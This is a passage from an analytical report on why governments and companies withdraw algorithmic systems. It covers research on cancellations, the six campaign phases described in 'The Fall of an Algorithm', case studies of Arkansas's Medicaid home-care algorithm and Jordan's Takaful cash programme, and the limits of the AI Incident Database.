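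Of the 31 withdrawals of systems already in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge, so at least four must have involved both.

Of the 19 legal actions, nine were city council votes to ban a technology and ten were court challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and in the other the operator stopped the system before the court reviewed it. These figures can't show how often lawsuits succeed, because when a challenge fails, the system usually stays in use and so never appears on a list of cancellations.

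### Who gets the credit

These factors are hard to separate in the case of Los Angeles. In 2018 a local campaign, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, demanded that the police department's inspector general review its data-driven policing, including the LASER and PredPol programmes. The inspector general's audit of March 2019 found too little oversight and inconsistent criteria. The next month, the police said they had ended LASER because its data were inconsistent, but according to one report they had already suspended it in August 2018, before the audit came out. They stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The police chief attributed this to the pandemic's effect on his budget, while a campaigner credited the coalition. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that they often couldn't establish from published documents how much media coverage had mattered.

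Some of the 61 cases have little to do with harmful outputs from machine learning. Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which paid about 150,000 civil servants late or wrongly, was failed office software. In another case, the software company Chef decided not to renew its contracts with US immigration agencies because its staff and customers objected to the separation of migrant families, although nobody had found a fault in its product.

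The cases also influenced one another. Thirteen American cities had banned public bodies from using face recognition, and Redden and colleagues consider *Gender Shades* particularly influential in raising the concerns behind such bans. Six of the cities are in Massachusetts, where a proposed state law had already started a debate, so their bans are weaker evidence than six unrelated decisions would be.

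### What a list of cancellations leaves out

To know whether media coverage makes withdrawal more likely, one would also have to count the systems that drew critical coverage and stayed in use. Suppose the governments in the study had 500 systems in use and withdrew 31, of which 17 had drawn critical coverage, as Redden and colleagues found. The table shows two possibilities for the other systems:

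| Systems with critical coverage | Withdrawn, with coverage | Withdrawn, without coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 500 | 17 of 50 (34%) | 14 of 450 (3%) |
| 300 of 500 | 17 of 300 (6%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

The study is compatible with both rows. In the first, agencies withdraw systems with critical coverage about 11 times as often as systems without it. In the second, critical coverage makes almost no difference to how often agencies withdraw a system.

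Searching the news for cases also overstates how often withdrawals follow critical coverage. Suppose agencies withdraw 100 systems, 20 of them after critical coverage. If researchers find 18 of those 20 but only 16 of the other 80, coverage will appear in 18 of their 34 cases, or 53%, when the true share is 20%. In the study, it appeared in 17 of 31 cases, or 55%.

A list of withdrawals can also make slow campaigns look successful. Australia's "robodebt" scheme sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay benefits. It ran for nearly four years despite the critical reviews, press reports and protests that Redden and colleagues describe. Such a list would also omit systems that were corrected and kept in use, such as the face analysis products that improved after public naming and the classifier that Meta changed on its Oversight Board's recommendation.

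Public registers would allow a better study. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already publish lists of the algorithms they use, and Redden and colleagues want governments at every level to do so. A researcher could start with every system on a register, follow them for five years, and compare the withdrawal rates of those that drew criticism and those that didn't. The comparison still wouldn't prove that criticism leads to withdrawal, since critics may pick the worst systems, which agencies might have dropped anyway.

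### Six phases of a campaign

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, partly avoided this problem by including campaigns that had not succeeded. They studied 40 systems that critics had wanted stopped, of which 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. They divide the process into six phases:

1. **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In Pittsburgh, a predictive policing pilot had run for 20 months before the public heard of it.
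2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a planned algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
3. **Dissemination.** Critics publicise what they know. Oregon decided to drop a child welfare algorithm two weeks after a news agency's story about such tools.
4. **Dialogue.** The operator answers its critics, or refuses to. An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused an activist of lying about the charity's chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
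5. **Decision.** The operator repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. **Death.** The operator moves to another way of working and may compensate people. The software can survive elsewhere. PredPol's maker, for instance, changed its name and still had police customers after Los Angeles left.

A campaign can skip phases or return to earlier ones. Campaigns also vary widely in length. The eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after the activist's screenshots of harmful diet advice spread online. Withdrawals that courts or regulators forced took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement.

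Johnson and colleagues think consumer products are withdrawn faster because users know they are dealing with software and can complain about it or stop using it, while people whose benefits depend on an algorithm may not know it exists. They also think a free-standing chatbot is easier to switch off than software on which an agency's other work depends. Both explanations are plausible, but the team arrived at them by reading and comparing cases, without a statistical test.

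The 24 abandoned systems out of 40 don't amount to a 60% success rate either, because the team chose cases with plenty of public documents, from a range of fields and countries, and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed nothing new. They also counted PredPol as abandoned because at least one police force had dropped it, even though others had not. Some of the 40 systems use hand-written rules. At least six of the systems, including PredPol, are also among the 61, so it isn't surprising that the two studies broadly agree.

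When operators abandoned a system already in use, they usually did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. Employers, for example, did not reread the job applications they had rejected. Britain, which replaced its algorithmic exam grades, was an exception. Withdrawing a system therefore protects people the system would have assessed later, but often does not help those whose complaints led to the withdrawal.

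### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Nurses had previously decided how much help each person needed with tasks such as washing and dressing. The new system, called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), seems to have been a fixed set of rules rather than a learned model.

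People discovered the harm because their hours of care fell. Within a year, about 100 of them went to Legal Aid of Arkansas, a legal charity. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours and lost between 20% and 60% of their care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. They weren't a random sample, and the booklet notes that the state had released no data on who had gained and who had lost. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the campaign's lawyers, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts.

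The lawsuits helped identify what was wrong as well as reach the final decision. The official in charge and senior members of his staff had to testify, and they admitted that they didn't understand the 16-page algorithm, an admission an outside tester could not have obtained.

The decision phase took about two years:

- By November 2016 a federal judge had ruled that the state hadn't given people adequate notice of the change in how it set their hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016)).
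- In November 2017 the state's highest court upheld a temporary order in favour of a group of disabled people who said they had lost 43% of their hours on average (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017)).
- On 14 May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, banned the algorithm until the state had properly adopted rules for it (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018)).
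- The state issued an emergency rule that same week so that it could carry on. Griffen suspended the rule and found the department in contempt of court (Associated Press (2018)).

Griffen banned the algorithm in May 2018 for lack of public notice, not because of the size of the cuts. The state could therefore have brought it back by following the correct procedure, and within days it tried a shortcut. Returning to the old method wasn't simple either. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official wrote that the state could not let nurses use their discretion, because the federal government had approved the programme on the basis of the algorithm. Johnson and colleagues describe this kind of dependence, which would have been an obstacle even for a state that wanted to stop using the algorithm.

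According to the lawyer's account, the legislature eventually told the state to get rid of the system. Arkansas adopted a new rule, and Griffen's court lifted its ban while the state's appeal was pending (*Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Supreme Court of Arkansas, 2019).

The replacement was simpler but still relied on algorithms. It classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyer says the campaign had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. In August 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit by three disabled people and to prevent future improper cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023)). This payment more likely concerns the replacement than RUGs, because the three complained that the state had ended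 people's care as well as reducing it. Johnson and colleagues, however, attribute the payment to RUGs.

By the definition used here, Arkansas withdrew RUGs, and outsiders deserve much of the credit. But some of the people these outsiders had helped then lost all their care under its replacement. A study that ended in 2019 would have missed those losses and counted the case as a clear success.

### Cash payments in Jordan

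Jordan's government launched Takaful, a programme of cash payments to poor families, in May 2019 with World Bank support. Its algorithm ranks applicants using 57 indicators of their circumstances, and officials have declined to publish the indicators. In October 2021 Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, began interviewing residents about the programme.

A year later, the agency in charge told the group that it had stopped using the algorithm to set payment amounts, after complaints that they were "arbitrary and confusing". It now used the algorithm to decide who was eligible. Johnson and colleagues class this as a repair. The change may have ended disputes over amounts, but a family that the algorithm wrongly classifies as ineligible loses the whole payment.

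Human Rights Watch reported in June 2023 that Jordan's algorithm wrongly excluded people in need, and several large media outlets covered the investigation. Jordan kept the system, which Johnson and colleagues recorded as still in use in early 2024. Their study covers no later date, so the system's status at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

Takaful went through discovery, diagnosis, dialogue and dissemination but was not abandoned. The only known change to it came in response to complaints, before the report and its publicity.

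The harm may have been easier to recognise in Arkansas than in Jordan. A woman in Arkansas whose care fell from 40 hours to 25 could compare the algorithm's decision with a nurse's earlier judgement. A family in Jordan that received nothing had no earlier figure to compare and couldn't see the indicators. The Arkansas campaign also had court orders that the state could not simply ignore. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more, or whether either did.

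### What incident databases record

A database of AI failures could help check these studies if it recorded who first noticed each problem and what happened next. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, was inspired by aviation, where specialists investigate accidents and publish their findings so that the whole industry can learn. The AI database has no investigators and relies on volunteers and editors to submit published reports, nearly all of them news stories.

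*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database names the developer, the operator and the people harmed, and it records who submitted each report. The fields the paper describes do not include who detected the harm, and submitters have often only read about the incident in the news. The database therefore can't show whether doctors, affected people or campaign groups find more problems.

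In 2023 its editors began marking reports in which a developer or operator publicly acknowledged an incident. By March 2025 they had marked 163 reports, covering 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read them and found that about 97% didn't meet the editors' definition. Many recorded the reactions of parents, campaigners or politicians, and others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. These promised improvement but didn't explain what the company had learned or would do differently.

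Companies did not seem more forthcoming when they were easy to identify. The same organisation had developed and operated the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but these made up only 33% of the incidents marked as having a response. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or the operator made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the developer or operator. For example, after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings and politicians called for new laws.

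These figures are weak evidence of how often operators correct a fault, because a company can repair a system without announcing it, or issue a statement and change nothing. With only 48 incidents, a few more or fewer would also shift the percentages noticeably.

The database has strong reporting biases too. Its contents depend on what journalists find surprising or controversial, and almost all its sources are in English. A handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports, so their interests also affect what it contains. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors. The number of reports about an incident doesn't measure public attention either. One prolific contributor told them that he or she stopped looking for articles when new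 ones added no information or time ran out.

The database is also not an independent check on the 40 cases, because Johnson and colleagues went through all its incidents up to the end of 2023 when looking for systems to study.
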